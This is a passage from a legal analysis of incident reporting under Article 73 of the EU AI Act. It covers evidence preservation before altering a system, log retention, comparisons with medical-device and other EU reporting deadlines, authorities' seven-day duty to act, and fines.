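Other parts of the Act require quick action. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authorities of any corrective action "taken", which suggests that the provider may act before informing them. Under Article 26(5), deployers must suspend use if they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions.

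A provider can usually comply with all of these rules by sending a very short notice. The provider could name the system and the incident, describe the change and when it will start, and list what it has preserved. The larger conflict is between containment and preservation, because saving a system's state can take longer than writing the notice.

The Act has no emergency exception to the duty of prior notice. If people are in danger and the provider cannot reach the authority, it should still act, then give notice as soon as possible and explain the delay. Protecting health and safety is one of the Act's main purposes, and an authority would find it hard to justify punishing a provider that had acted to protect people and kept the evidence.

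Notice and preservation matter more for some actions than for others. Suppose an AI system ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service, a use listed in Annex III. After an update on Monday, it starts giving heart attacks too low a priority, and on Thursday a patient dies.

If the provider suspends access, the ambulance service goes back to ranking calls by hand. The Act's wording does not require prior notice, because the provider is changing who can use the system, not the system itself. Under the draft, the provider would need to give notice first only if the suspension could impair the authorities' assessment, for example by disabling monitoring tools or erasing the server's working memory. The provider should save that memory and the queue of calls, record the time of the suspension and stop any automatic deletion. It also has to consider whether slower ranking by hand would endanger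 other patients.

The provider should give notice before rolling back to last week's version, because it is replacing software that was directly involved in the death, which is the first factor in the draft. Under the Act's wording, notice is clearly necessary if the provider wants to see whether the error disappears and could lose evidence in the process. The provider should keep Monday's version with its settings, any data that the older version might overwrite, and records of later calls, and it should record the exact time of the switch. If the errors stop after the rollback, the update becomes the likely cause, although the mix of calls may have changed as well.

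**Adding a filter.** A filter could send every call that mentions chest pain to a human dispatcher. This leaves the model unchanged but alters the system, and anyone who later tests the live system may see correct results and miss the fault. The provider should again notify the authority first. It should keep the version without the filter. It should also record each call the filter catches and the priority the model would have given it, because otherwise nobody will know how often the fault recurs.

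Retraining the model changes its weights, so it is the action most likely to erase the cause. It usually takes days or weeks, so a provider would find it hard to claim that it had no time to tell the authority first. The provider can retrain a separate copy without altering the system concerned, but should notify the authority before replacing the live version. It should keep the old weights, the original training data, and the training code and settings, because an investigator may need them to find out why the model learned to rank heart attacks too low.

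Retraining can also require a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), reproduced by Medienanstalt RLP (2025), a German media regulator, counts a change as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. This test is separate from the one for prior notice, so adding a small filter could require notice without being a substantial modification.

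A significant redesign can also end an older system's exemption from the high-risk rules, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes. The provider of an exempt system therefore has a reason to roll it back rather than redesign it, even when the redesign would be safer.

### What a provider has to save

A saved model is rarely enough to reproduce an incident, because the output also depends on the software and data around it.

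| Component | What it is | How a provider can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned parameters | Retraining overwrites them, or a supplier retires the model |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Someone edits the text and keeps no old version |
| Configuration | Thresholds, filters, permissions and settings for randomness | Someone changes a setting through a control panel that keeps no history |
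| Retrieval data | Documents or records that the system looks up before it answers | A nightly refresh replaces them |
| Tool versions | Other software and services that the system calls | An outside company updates its service |
| Logs | Records of times, inputs, outputs and errors | Automatic deletion |

In the ambulance example, the system might look up how many beds each hospital has. An investigator would need the figures from the minute of the call on Thursday, because today's figures could produce a different ranking.

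*Evidence Preservation (Art. 73(6))*, a technical compliance guide, recommends scripts that automatically save the state of the system whenever a critical alert occurs. According to the guide, engineers should capture this state before they stop a harmful system or at the same moment. Doing both together is a good aim, but the provider can't always wait for a backup. If a full copy takes forty minutes and the system is misdirecting ambulances, the provider should stop it first and save what remains. Automatic scripts are valuable because they make it less likely that the provider will have to choose between stopping the system and saving its full state.

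Lack of storage is seldom a good excuse for not preserving a copy of the system. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Logs and retrieval data can be larger, but a provider can usually limit what it keeps to the period around the incident.

The authority also needs to know that nobody has changed the copy. A provider can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it with the initial report. AFME proposed going further by letting providers attach logs, model and dataset versions and other technical documents to the report through a secure channel. This would put evidence beyond the provider's control early. It would work well for logs, but companies will be reluctant to hand over weights, and a hash gives much of the same protection without revealing them.

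### Logging and log retention

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must record events that are useful for identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and letting deployers check how it operates. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

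For other systems, the provider has more discretion over what to record. A log could show that version 3.1 of a recruitment filter rejected an applicant at 10:02 but omit the text of her application. This may be enough to count rejections, but not to replay the decision. A provider that wants to be able to investigate incidents has to design its logs so that decisions can be replayed.

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period for either group. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. All three articles are in the postponed sections of Chapter III, so they will start to apply when the other high-risk rules do.

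Keeping logs for six months is usually enough after a sudden accident, because people notice a death or a wrecked substation at once. It is often too short for discrimination, which may show up only when someone compares many decisions. If a filter rejects a woman on 10 January 2028, the provider and the employer may be free to delete the log from 10 July. A survey in September might reveal that the filter treated women worse, but the record of her rejection could already be gone. An investigator would also want records from before the faulty update for comparison, and those would disappear even sooner.

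By contrast, Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after they place the system on the market. An authority investigating an old incident may therefore be able to read how the provider designed the system but have no record of what the system did.

Data protection law is the main argument against longer retention. Logs can contain applicants' career histories or callers' medical complaints, and keeping all of them for years would expose people who were never part of an incident. It would be better to keep the general retention period short and suspend deletion of relevant records as soon as an incident comes to light. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not expressly require this, but a provider that lets its deletion schedule run during an investigation fails to protect evidence it needs under Article 73(6). Under the Commission's interpretation, the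 loss could also count as an alteration that required notice.

### Systems that change without a decision by the provider

Some systems keep learning after release. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for this, but Article 73(6) assumes that somebody decides to alter the system. Suppose the ambulance system adjusts its ranking every night using patients' outcomes. If the provider learns on Monday morning of a death the previous Thursday, the system has already changed four times.

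A nightly adjustment is not an investigation, so the Act's wording does not require the provider to give notice of it. The draft probably does require notice, because the adjustment modifies the decision-making algorithm and can prevent anyone from reconstructing the incident. The provider should therefore switch off learning as soon as it suspects an incident. Switching it off changes the configuration but protects the evidence, so it falls outside the draft's reference to negative effects.

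To restore Thursday's version of the model, the provider needs regular copies or a record from which it can rebuild each state, because switching off learning does not undo earlier changes. For a two-gigabyte model, six months of nightly copies (about 180) would take up about 360 gigabytes.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system that the provider planned in advance and documented for the original conformity assessment are not substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. They can still destroy evidence, so this exemption should not extend to the duty to notify the authority first.

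Systems built on another company's model are harder to preserve. AFME gave the Commission the example of a recruitment system that becomes biased against one group when its supplier updates the underlying model. The recruitment company has altered nothing, and Article 73(6) does not bind the supplier as the model's developer. If a later update from the supplier happens to remove the bias, the company may be unable to show what went wrong.

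The company can secure access to old versions in its contract, and it can choose a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one. A company that downloads an open-weight model can save its own copy. If the company itself moves to a newer version after the incident, it is changing a component that was directly involved and should notify the authority first.

Several systems may also cause an incident together. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft assumes a single system behind each incident. They cite pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. This matters for preserving evidence because Article 73(6) refers to "the AI system concerned". If two companies' systems interact and only one company knows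 about the harm, the other may update its system and remove part of the evidence.

The phrase "the AI system concerned" may refer to each system that contributed to an incident, and Article 72 already requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But a provider cannot preserve evidence of an incident it has not heard about. The authority that receives the first report would have to warn the other providers quickly, and the draft does not yet explain how.

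### No equivalent rule for general-purpose models

Commitment 9 of the Code has no rule on altering a model after an incident. A Signatory can retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt or replace its safeguards without telling the AI Office first. The Commission's draft guidance does not add one, since it covers high-risk systems and refers providers of general-purpose models to Commitment 9.

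Several measures in the Code help indirectly. A Signatory's reports must describe its response to the incident, so the AI Office will eventually learn of important changes. A Signatory must also keep incident records, which describe the model's behaviour but need not include a copy of the model. Measure 10.1 requires detailed documentation of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, but this doesn't preserve the model either.

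The nearest substitute is the duty to update the Model Report, the document in which a Signatory explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If a deliberate change materially undermines that explanation, Measure 7.6 requires the Signatory to update the report before releasing the changed model. Most repairs after an incident make a model safer, so they are unlikely to undermine the explanation, but they can still remove the evidence of what went wrong.

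The AI Office could also demand information and evaluate a model, and its access under Article 92 can include the source code. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft implementing regulation sets out how these evaluations would work and how the Commission would select independent experts to take part.

These powers are useful only if the relevant version still exists when the AI Office asks for it. The Act does not expressly empower the Office to order a company to freeze a model or keep its logs, although the Office could ask informally on the day it receives a report. It could also argue that a company that destroys evidence has failed to "keep track of" and "document" relevant information, as Article 55(1)(c) requires. That argument is reasonable for logs that explain an incident but less certain for a full copy of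 the model.

The omission has a practical justification. Developers of large models may adjust their filters many times a day, and during an attack they need to respond faster than any exchange with a regulator would allow. But their models also reach far more people than most high-risk systems, so losing the evidence can have wider consequences. The Code could address both concerns by requiring Signatories to save the affected version and its logs as soon as they suspect a serious incident, while letting them change the live model without notice. Until it does, a Signatory can save these voluntarily and list them in its initial report.

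## Deadlines in other EU laws: origins, overlaps and track record

Article 73 is largely adapted from the EU's law on medical devices. Articles 87 and 89 of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), already set reporting deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days, allowed an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and banned altering the device before informing the authority. Some sentences in the two laws differ by only a few words.

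The Regulation cut the deadline for reporting the least severe group of serious device incidents from 30 days to 15, according to the consultancy Oriel STAT. *Materiovigilance in Perspective*, a review of device reporting worldwide, still gives the European limits as two, ten and 30 days.

### What the legislature changed for AI

| | Medical devices (Articles 87 and 89) | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) |
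|---|---|---|
| Two days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Ten days | Death, or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
| Fifteen days | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents |
| General test for the causal link | "reasonably possible" | "reasonable likelihood" |
| Company unsure whether it must report | It must report in time | No rule |
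| Many similar incidents | Periodic summaries, if the authority agrees | No rule |
| Repairs to products in use | Report in advance, except in urgent cases | No separate rule |
| End of the investigation | Final report with the findings | Complete report, contents not specified |

The two-day limit changed most between the device rules and the AI Act. A device manufacturer has two days to report after learning of a public health threat, which may be before anybody is hurt. Under the AI Act, the two-day limit applies to infrastructure only once the disruption is irreversible. The definition of a serious incident also narrowed, from potential to actual harm. According to guidance from the expert group on the device rules (MDCG, 2023), an incident with a device can be serious because of its potential outcome. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that an infusion pump was about to deliver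 ten times the right dose, even if a nurse stopped it. Article 73 of the AI Act, however, requires no report when an AI system gives a heart attack the lowest priority and an ambulance dispatcher notices in time.

An AI provider can also wait longer than a medical device manufacturer when the evidence is weak. Under Article 87(7) of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. Article 73 of the AI Act has no such rule, and it requires a likely causal link before a report is due, whereas a possible link is enough for devices. The legislature may have wanted to spare authorities many doubtful reports, but the change is hard to defend on technical grounds because it is often harder to establish why an AI system failed than why a device such as a pump did.

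Article 73 of the AI Act also lacks a duty to report harm that is visible only in statistics. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in lesser incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Many AI failures are visible only as this kind of increase. For example, a recruitment filter's error rate might double after an update without any single rejection standing out. Its provider would have nothing to report under Article 73 until the errors amounted to a serious incident.

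The device rules treat repairs separately from investigations. Article 87(8) requires a manufacturer to report a repair to devices in use before starting it, unless it has to act immediately, while Article 89(1) bans investigations that alter the device before the authority has been told of them. Article 73 copies only the rule on investigations, which weakens the Commission's view that prior notice also covers emergency patches to an AI system. Article 89(1), like Article 73(6), lists corrective action as part of the investigation, yet the legislature still gave repairs a separate provision. If the Commission keeps its reading, it could at least adopt Article 87(8)'s exception for urgent cases.

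Device authorities must also monitor the manufacturer's investigation, and they may intervene or begin an independent one. Article 73 mentions neither power. However, the device rules set no fixed date for the manufacturer's final report, so there is a precedent for the lack of a deadline for the complete report on an AI incident.

### How often companies miss such deadlines

US law generally gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined whether manufacturers met this deadline by comparing the date each said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, received between September 2019 and December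 2022.

According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% of the reports arrived within 30 days, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The headline figure of over 1.2 million reports outside the deadline appears to include these. Of the reports with usable dates, 600,497 (16%) took more than 30 days to arrive.

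Two-thirds of these late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The time needed to collect facts is a difficult explanation for delays that long, though Everhart and colleagues could not determine why the manufacturers were late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Manufacturers were late with at least 7.4% of reports on deaths, 12.8% of those on injuries and 14.0% of those on malfunctions. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk class.

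These figures probably understate the problem. The manufacturers supplied the starting dates themselves, and a study of reports received cannot count those never filed. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that possible underreporting means the FDA database cannot show how common any type of event is.

A company can only report an incident it has heard about. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event with a device (16 studies, 4,881 participants) and about 17% had ever reported one (17 studies, 5,373 participants). The results varied widely between studies, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that many people who see an incident don't report it. This is a risk for AI as well, because a provider often depends on deployers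 to learn of harm.

EU data protection law requires companies to report a data breach within 72 hours of learning of it. Booking.com learned of a breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €475,000 for reporting 22 days late. One fine is little evidence of how many companies report late, but it shows that an authority can punish a delay regardless of how it judges the company's security.

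The American results are only a loose guide to Article 73. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned malfunctions, many of which would not be serious incidents under the AI Act. At least 12.7% of the reports of deaths and injuries were late. The American time limit is also twice as long as the longest one in Article 73, so companies that reported at the same speed would miss the European deadlines more often. However, a maker of glucose monitors may handle thousands of complaints a year and fall behind, while most AI providers will seldom have to report anything and are more likely to fail by not recognising a reportable incident.

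Two of the findings apply more easily to AI. If a few companies cause most of the delays, an authority can achieve a lot by pursuing those few. Without valid dates, an authority cannot tell who was late, so the date fields on the Commission's draft form should be compulsory. An editorial published with the study also argues for active surveillance, which uses data from routine care instead of waiting for manufacturers to report. The AI equivalent would be for authorities to test systems in use. This would help most with discrimination that no individual applicant can see.

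### AI in medical devices: Article 73(10)

Article 73 borrows from the device rules, but most of it does not apply to devices. Under Article 73(10), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of a high-risk AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The same applies to in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests. Each Member State chooses the authority that receives these reports.

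Most AI systems that diagnose patients are medical devices, so if one contributes to a death, its manufacturer reports under Article 87 of the device rules rather than Article 73(4) of the AI Act. Both allow ten days. The AI Act's limit matters for other products and uses, such as lifts, toys and some systems that rank emergency calls.

A single fault can still require both reports. Suppose a skin-cancer detector misses melanomas more often on dark skin. The manufacturer must report the missed cancers to the device authority if patients' health seriously deteriorates or might do so. The unequal treatment may also be a large-scale infringement of equal-treatment law, which the manufacturer must report under the AI Act within fifteen days, or within two if it is widespread.

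This division may not last, because a European Commission (2025) proposal would revise the device rules and amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. If the legislature moved medical devices to Section B of that list, Article 73 would no longer apply to them, even for incidents involving fundamental rights.

### Equivalent reporting rules: Article 73(9)

Article 73(9) gives similar relief to providers of Annex III systems who are subject to "equivalent" reporting obligations under other EU law. The Act does not define the word. In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission treats four laws as equivalent:

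- the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity;
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which aims to keep essential services running;
- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the information technology of financial companies;
- Regulation 2025/302, which contains the reporting forms for DORA.

These laws require a first report within a day, sooner than Article 73 does. But they mainly concern disruption and the security of computer systems, so they do not cover every harm in the AI Act. For example, an AI system at a waterworks might open the wrong valve and scald a worker without interrupting the supply, and without anyone having tampered with the software. The operator may then have nothing to report under either directive. On the Commission's reading, the provider would not have to report the injury under Article 73 either.

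The relief from reporting may also remove the duty to investigate and the ban on altering the system. Both are in Article 73(6), where the duty to investigate begins "following the reporting of a serious incident", so a provider that does not have to report could argue that neither applies. This hardly matters for medical devices, because Article 89 has both rules. NIS2 and DORA require the root cause in the final report, but neither has a similar rule on altering the system.

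Because the draft exempts the whole infrastructure category of Annex III, the two-day limit would apply to little besides products in Annex I. It could still cover other Annex III systems whose failure damages infrastructure, such as a system for assessing benefit claims that irreparably corrupts a government's records and comes from a software firm with no reporting duty under another law. A utility that developed its own system would be exempt even if the draft exempts only providers that must themselves report under another law.

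The draft also describes digital infrastructure and banks as subject to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, but Article 8 of that directive excludes both from its reporting duty because other laws already cover them. The mistake changes little in practice, since NIS2 and DORA still apply, but it is another reason to wait for a final text.

In finance, the exemption covers AI systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The draft applies it where the AI systems "are considered financial entities", which must refer to their providers. A bank that develops its own scoring system is a financial entity, so under the AI Act it reports only rights infringements. The draft's example of such an infringement is a model that uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. A software company that sells the same system to banks is usually not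 a financial entity, so it must report every kind of serious incident.

The Commission has promised to explain how Article 73 fits with data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules for products such as lifts and toys. Until then, under the draft, a provider may have to report the same product failure twice.

### The other deadlines

| Law | Who reports what | First report | Later reports |
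|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important entities: significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours | Final report within one month of the notification |
| DORA | Financial entities: major incidents involving information technology | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first report; final report within one month of the latest intermediate one |
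| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data: breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 72 hours of awareness | Missing information without undue further delay; no fixed date |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products: exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours | Vulnerability: 14 days after a fix is available. Incident: one month after the notification |
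| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Critical entities: incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service, or could do so | Within 24 hours of awareness, unless operationally unable | Detailed report within one month, where relevant |

The DORA limits come from a separate act, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301. The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026.

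The first deadline in all five laws is set in hours. The longer limits in Article 73 are reasonable for harm that takes time to recognise, such as discrimination, but less reasonable for a system that fails visibly.

### A failure at a bank

Suppose a bank has developed its own credit-scoring system. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 7 March 2028, its staff discover that an overnight update has crashed the loan service and sent 20,000 customers the income records of strangers. At 3 p.m. the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA, and at 6 p.m. it files its first report. Its deadlines are then as follows:

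- **Tuesday 7 March, 7 p.m.:** first report under DORA, to the financial supervisor. The bank has met this deadline with an hour to spare.
- **Friday 10 March, 9 a.m.:** notification under the GDPR, to the data protection authority.
- **Friday 10 March, 6 p.m.:** intermediate report under DORA.
- **Wednesday 22 March:** report under Article 73, if the exposure is a reportable infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.
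- **Monday 10 April:** final report under DORA, if the bank filed the intermediate report on 10 March and has not updated it since.

The bank must also tell its customers without undue delay, because strangers now hold their financial records, which probably puts them at high risk. It does not report separately under NIS2, since DORA replaces those rules for banks. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to a system that the bank built for itself and never put on the market.

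The hardest question in the example is whether the bank has to report under Article 73. As a financial entity, it has to report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, but a data breach does not automatically mean that the bank infringed the GDPR, which requires appropriate, not perfect, security. An untested update that sends out thousands of records is strong evidence of an infringement, and 20,000 people is probably enough to meet the Commission's test of scale, so the prudent course is to report.

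If the update exposed customers in three Member States, the infringement could be widespread, and the report would be due on Thursday 9 March, a day before the GDPR notification. The report might go to a familiar authority, because under Article 74(6) of the AI Act the financial supervisor is normally also the market surveillance authority for AI systems that banks use in their financial services.

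If the bank had bought the system, more companies would have to act. The bank would keep its duties under DORA and the GDPR. As a deployer, it would also have to inform the supplier immediately, which under the draft means by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The supplier could not rely on the exemption for financial entities, so it would have to consider all four harms under Article 73. If the fault had severely compromised the security of a product it sells, it might also have to send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours of learning of it.

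### The proposed single entry point

There is no single EU portal for these reports yet. In November 2025, the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. A company would report once through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass the information to each authority. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* says the portal would cover the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the EU's rules on electronic identification. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* adds the Cyber Resilience Act, but neither article mentions Article 73 of the AI Act.

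In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the legislature to include the AI Act in the portal. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal itself in their March 2026 *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. According to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*, they argued that national reporting channels already work and that an EU platform could add another layer. Most of the companies concerned also operate mainly in one country. The governments' most serious objection was that a central store of information about weaknesses in 27 countries would be an attractive target for attackers.

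These governments largely prevailed in the Council, which announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Each Member State would set up its own entry point, supported by an EU-level information point, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. This arrangement reduces the security risk but does less for companies that operate across borders. Months earlier, *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), from the marketing industry association FEDMA, had called for one mechanism "in place of 27 fragmented contact points".

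The Council would also change the GDPR deadline. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), organisations would have 96 hours to report a breach, and would have to report it only if it was likely to result in a high risk to people. The bank in the example would then have until Saturday morning. If it had to report in only one country, it could file its DORA and GDPR reports through one national portal. Its Article 73 report would still go through a separate channel unless the legislature adds the AI Act to the portal.

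None of this is law. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated 24 November.

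## What authorities do with a report, and the penalties for failing to file

After a provider files a report under Article 73, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, although the provider may not yet know what caused the incident. The AI Office has no fixed deadline for responding to reports about general-purpose models. The Act sets a clear maximum fine for a late report about a general-purpose model, but not for a late report to a national authority.

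### Seven days to act

Article 73(8) requires authorities to take measures "as provided for in Article 19" of the EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Under Article 19 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024), authorities must ban the sale of a product that presents a serious risk, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk. For an AI system, withdrawal means stopping the supply to new customers, and recall can mean disabling the system for existing users.

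Many serious incidents do not justify such strong measures. Article 73(8) cannot require them after every report, because under Article 73(11) authorities must tell the Commission about each serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it". The better reading is that the authority has seven days to decide whether the system presents a serious risk, and must act if it does. For lesser risks, Article 16 of the market surveillance regulation allows milder measures, such as a warning to users or a repair by a deadline the authority sets. Article 73(8) does not mention Article 16, so the seven days may not apply to these measures.

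The deadline also conflicts with the provider's right to be heard. Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority orders anything. If an authority receives a report on Monday 17 January 2028 and invites comments the same day, the ten days end on Monday 31 January, a week after the deadline for acting. The authority can order the measure first and hear the company afterwards only if the matter is urgent, and it must then review the measure promptly. Urgency is easy to show if an AI system that ranks emergency calls has contributed to a death and is still in use, but harder if the system is a recruitment filter that the employer has already switched off.

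An authority can decide whether a system is dangerous without knowing the cause. Article 19 requires a risk assessment based on the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. If the emergency-call system repeatedly gives heart attacks too low a priority in tests, the authority can stop its use before anyone knows why.

Seven days is much less realistic when nobody knows whether the system contributed to the harm. The authority can demand documents and software, inspect premises unannounced and reverse-engineer the product. But Member States may require court approval for these powers, and an authority that needs information from another Member State may have to wait 30 days for it.

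An authority's seven-day deadline runs from the first notification, even an incomplete one, and nothing in Article 73 restarts it when the complete report arrives. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* repeats the deadline without explaining how to meet it. An authority can reasonably use the seven days to make an initial decision on whether people are in danger, then revisit it as it learns more.

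All of this requires an authority that is ready to act. The Omnibus was partly a response to delays in setting up the national authorities, but its recitals do not include the number of Member States that were late, and there appears to be no reliable public count of working authorities. An authority named in national law also still needs staff who can test an AI system. A lack of ready authorities does little harm while Article 73 binds almost nobody, but it would matter in December 2027.

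### Who else learns of the incident

If the incident infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights, Article 73(7) requires the market surveillance authority to inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body or a data protection authority. Under the Act, these bodies could previously request a provider's documentation directly. The Omnibus, published as EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any documents it lacks from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question a company.

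Under Article 73(11), national authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately. They use the procedure in Article 20 of the market surveillance regulation, which runs through RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products (now called Safety Gate). The notification covers the product's identity, its supply chain, the risk, and any action by the authority or the company. These fields are poorly suited to an incident where no measure has been taken, because Article 20 was written for measures against serious risks that extend beyond one country.

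The draft guidance does not settle what the Commission does with this information. It has only a placeholder that mentions an alert system for other authorities. The AI Board, made up of Member State representatives, "may" evaluate and review the reporting. If a recruitment tool discriminates in Germany and employers in Poland use the same version, the Polish authority's chance of acting early depends on how quickly the Commission passes on the warning.

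### When the AI Office takes the national authority's place

Article 75(1) puts the AI Office in charge when one company or group develops both a system and its underlying model, or when a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on its Gemini model, it would report any serious incident to the AI Office, while a start-up that licensed Gemini for the same purpose would report to the national authority.

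In addition to the exceptions for Annex I products and critical infrastructure, national authorities remain responsible for systems for the administration of justice and for certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A bank that built a credit-scoring system on its own model would therefore still report to its financial supervisor.

The seven-day limit also applies to the AI Office, because Article 75(1a) incorporates paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73. However, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers when a national authority asks it to examine a suspected breach. Before it bans or recalls a system in a Member State, it must notify the authority there, so that authority will learn of the planned measure even if it did not receive the incident report.

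The Omnibus gave the Office detailed powers over these systems. Its officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. Under Article 75a(6), the Office can also order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance.

The Act contains no such retention order for general-purpose models. But Article 75(1) also covers systems that are not high-risk, so if a model caused harm through its developer's own chatbot, the Office could order the developer to keep the chatbot's logs. The Office would have to use the order to supervise the chatbot, and could not use it simply to get around the limits of its powers over models.

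### Reports on general-purpose models

When a developer reports an incident under Article 55, the Act does not require the AI Office to reply or to act by a set date. Articles 91 to 93 set out what the Office can do. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary.

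Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measures after an incident. It can request risk mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to report. The most severe measure is to request that the model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. This must be necessary and appropriate, but Article 93 as worded does not require a prior evaluation.

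Much will depend on informal dialogues with developers, which the European Commission prefers and expects to continue or intensify. A developer that wants to keep good relations with its regulator may agree to a new safeguard within days, without any evaluation. If it refuses, the formal route could take months.

A duty to acknowledge each report within seven days and say whether an investigation will follow would add little work for the Office. It may be reasonable to set no deadline for the rest of its response, because testing a frontier model takes longer than testing a lift controller, and a rushed order could affect millions of users.

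### The fines

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. A late incident report can count as an infringement of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation". The Commission must consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the amount, so Signatories may receive a lower fine.

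The penalties for high-risk systems are less clear. Article 99(4), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*, lists the provisions that a company can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching. Article 73 is not on the list, and the Omnibus did not add it. A national authority that wants to fine a provider for a late report has three possible routes.

One way to penalise a failure to report is through the rules on the provider's quality management system. Article 99(4) sets fines for breaching Article 16, which requires a system that meets Article 17, and Article 17 requires procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no procedure is clearly in breach, but one that has a sound procedure and files a single report three days late has a good defence, because one mistake does not prove that the procedure was inadequate.

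Article 20 offers a firmer basis for penalties. Once a provider becomes aware that its system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 16 also includes this duty. If a faulty system is still in use, a provider that delays its incident report will often have broken Article 20 too. Article 20 is a weaker basis if the danger had ended before the provider learned of it.

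The remaining route to a penalty is national law. Article 99(1), as amended by the Omnibus, requires Member States to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, which includes a breach of Article 73. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but the Act does not set the amount. The same late report could therefore lead to a warning in one country and a large fine in another.

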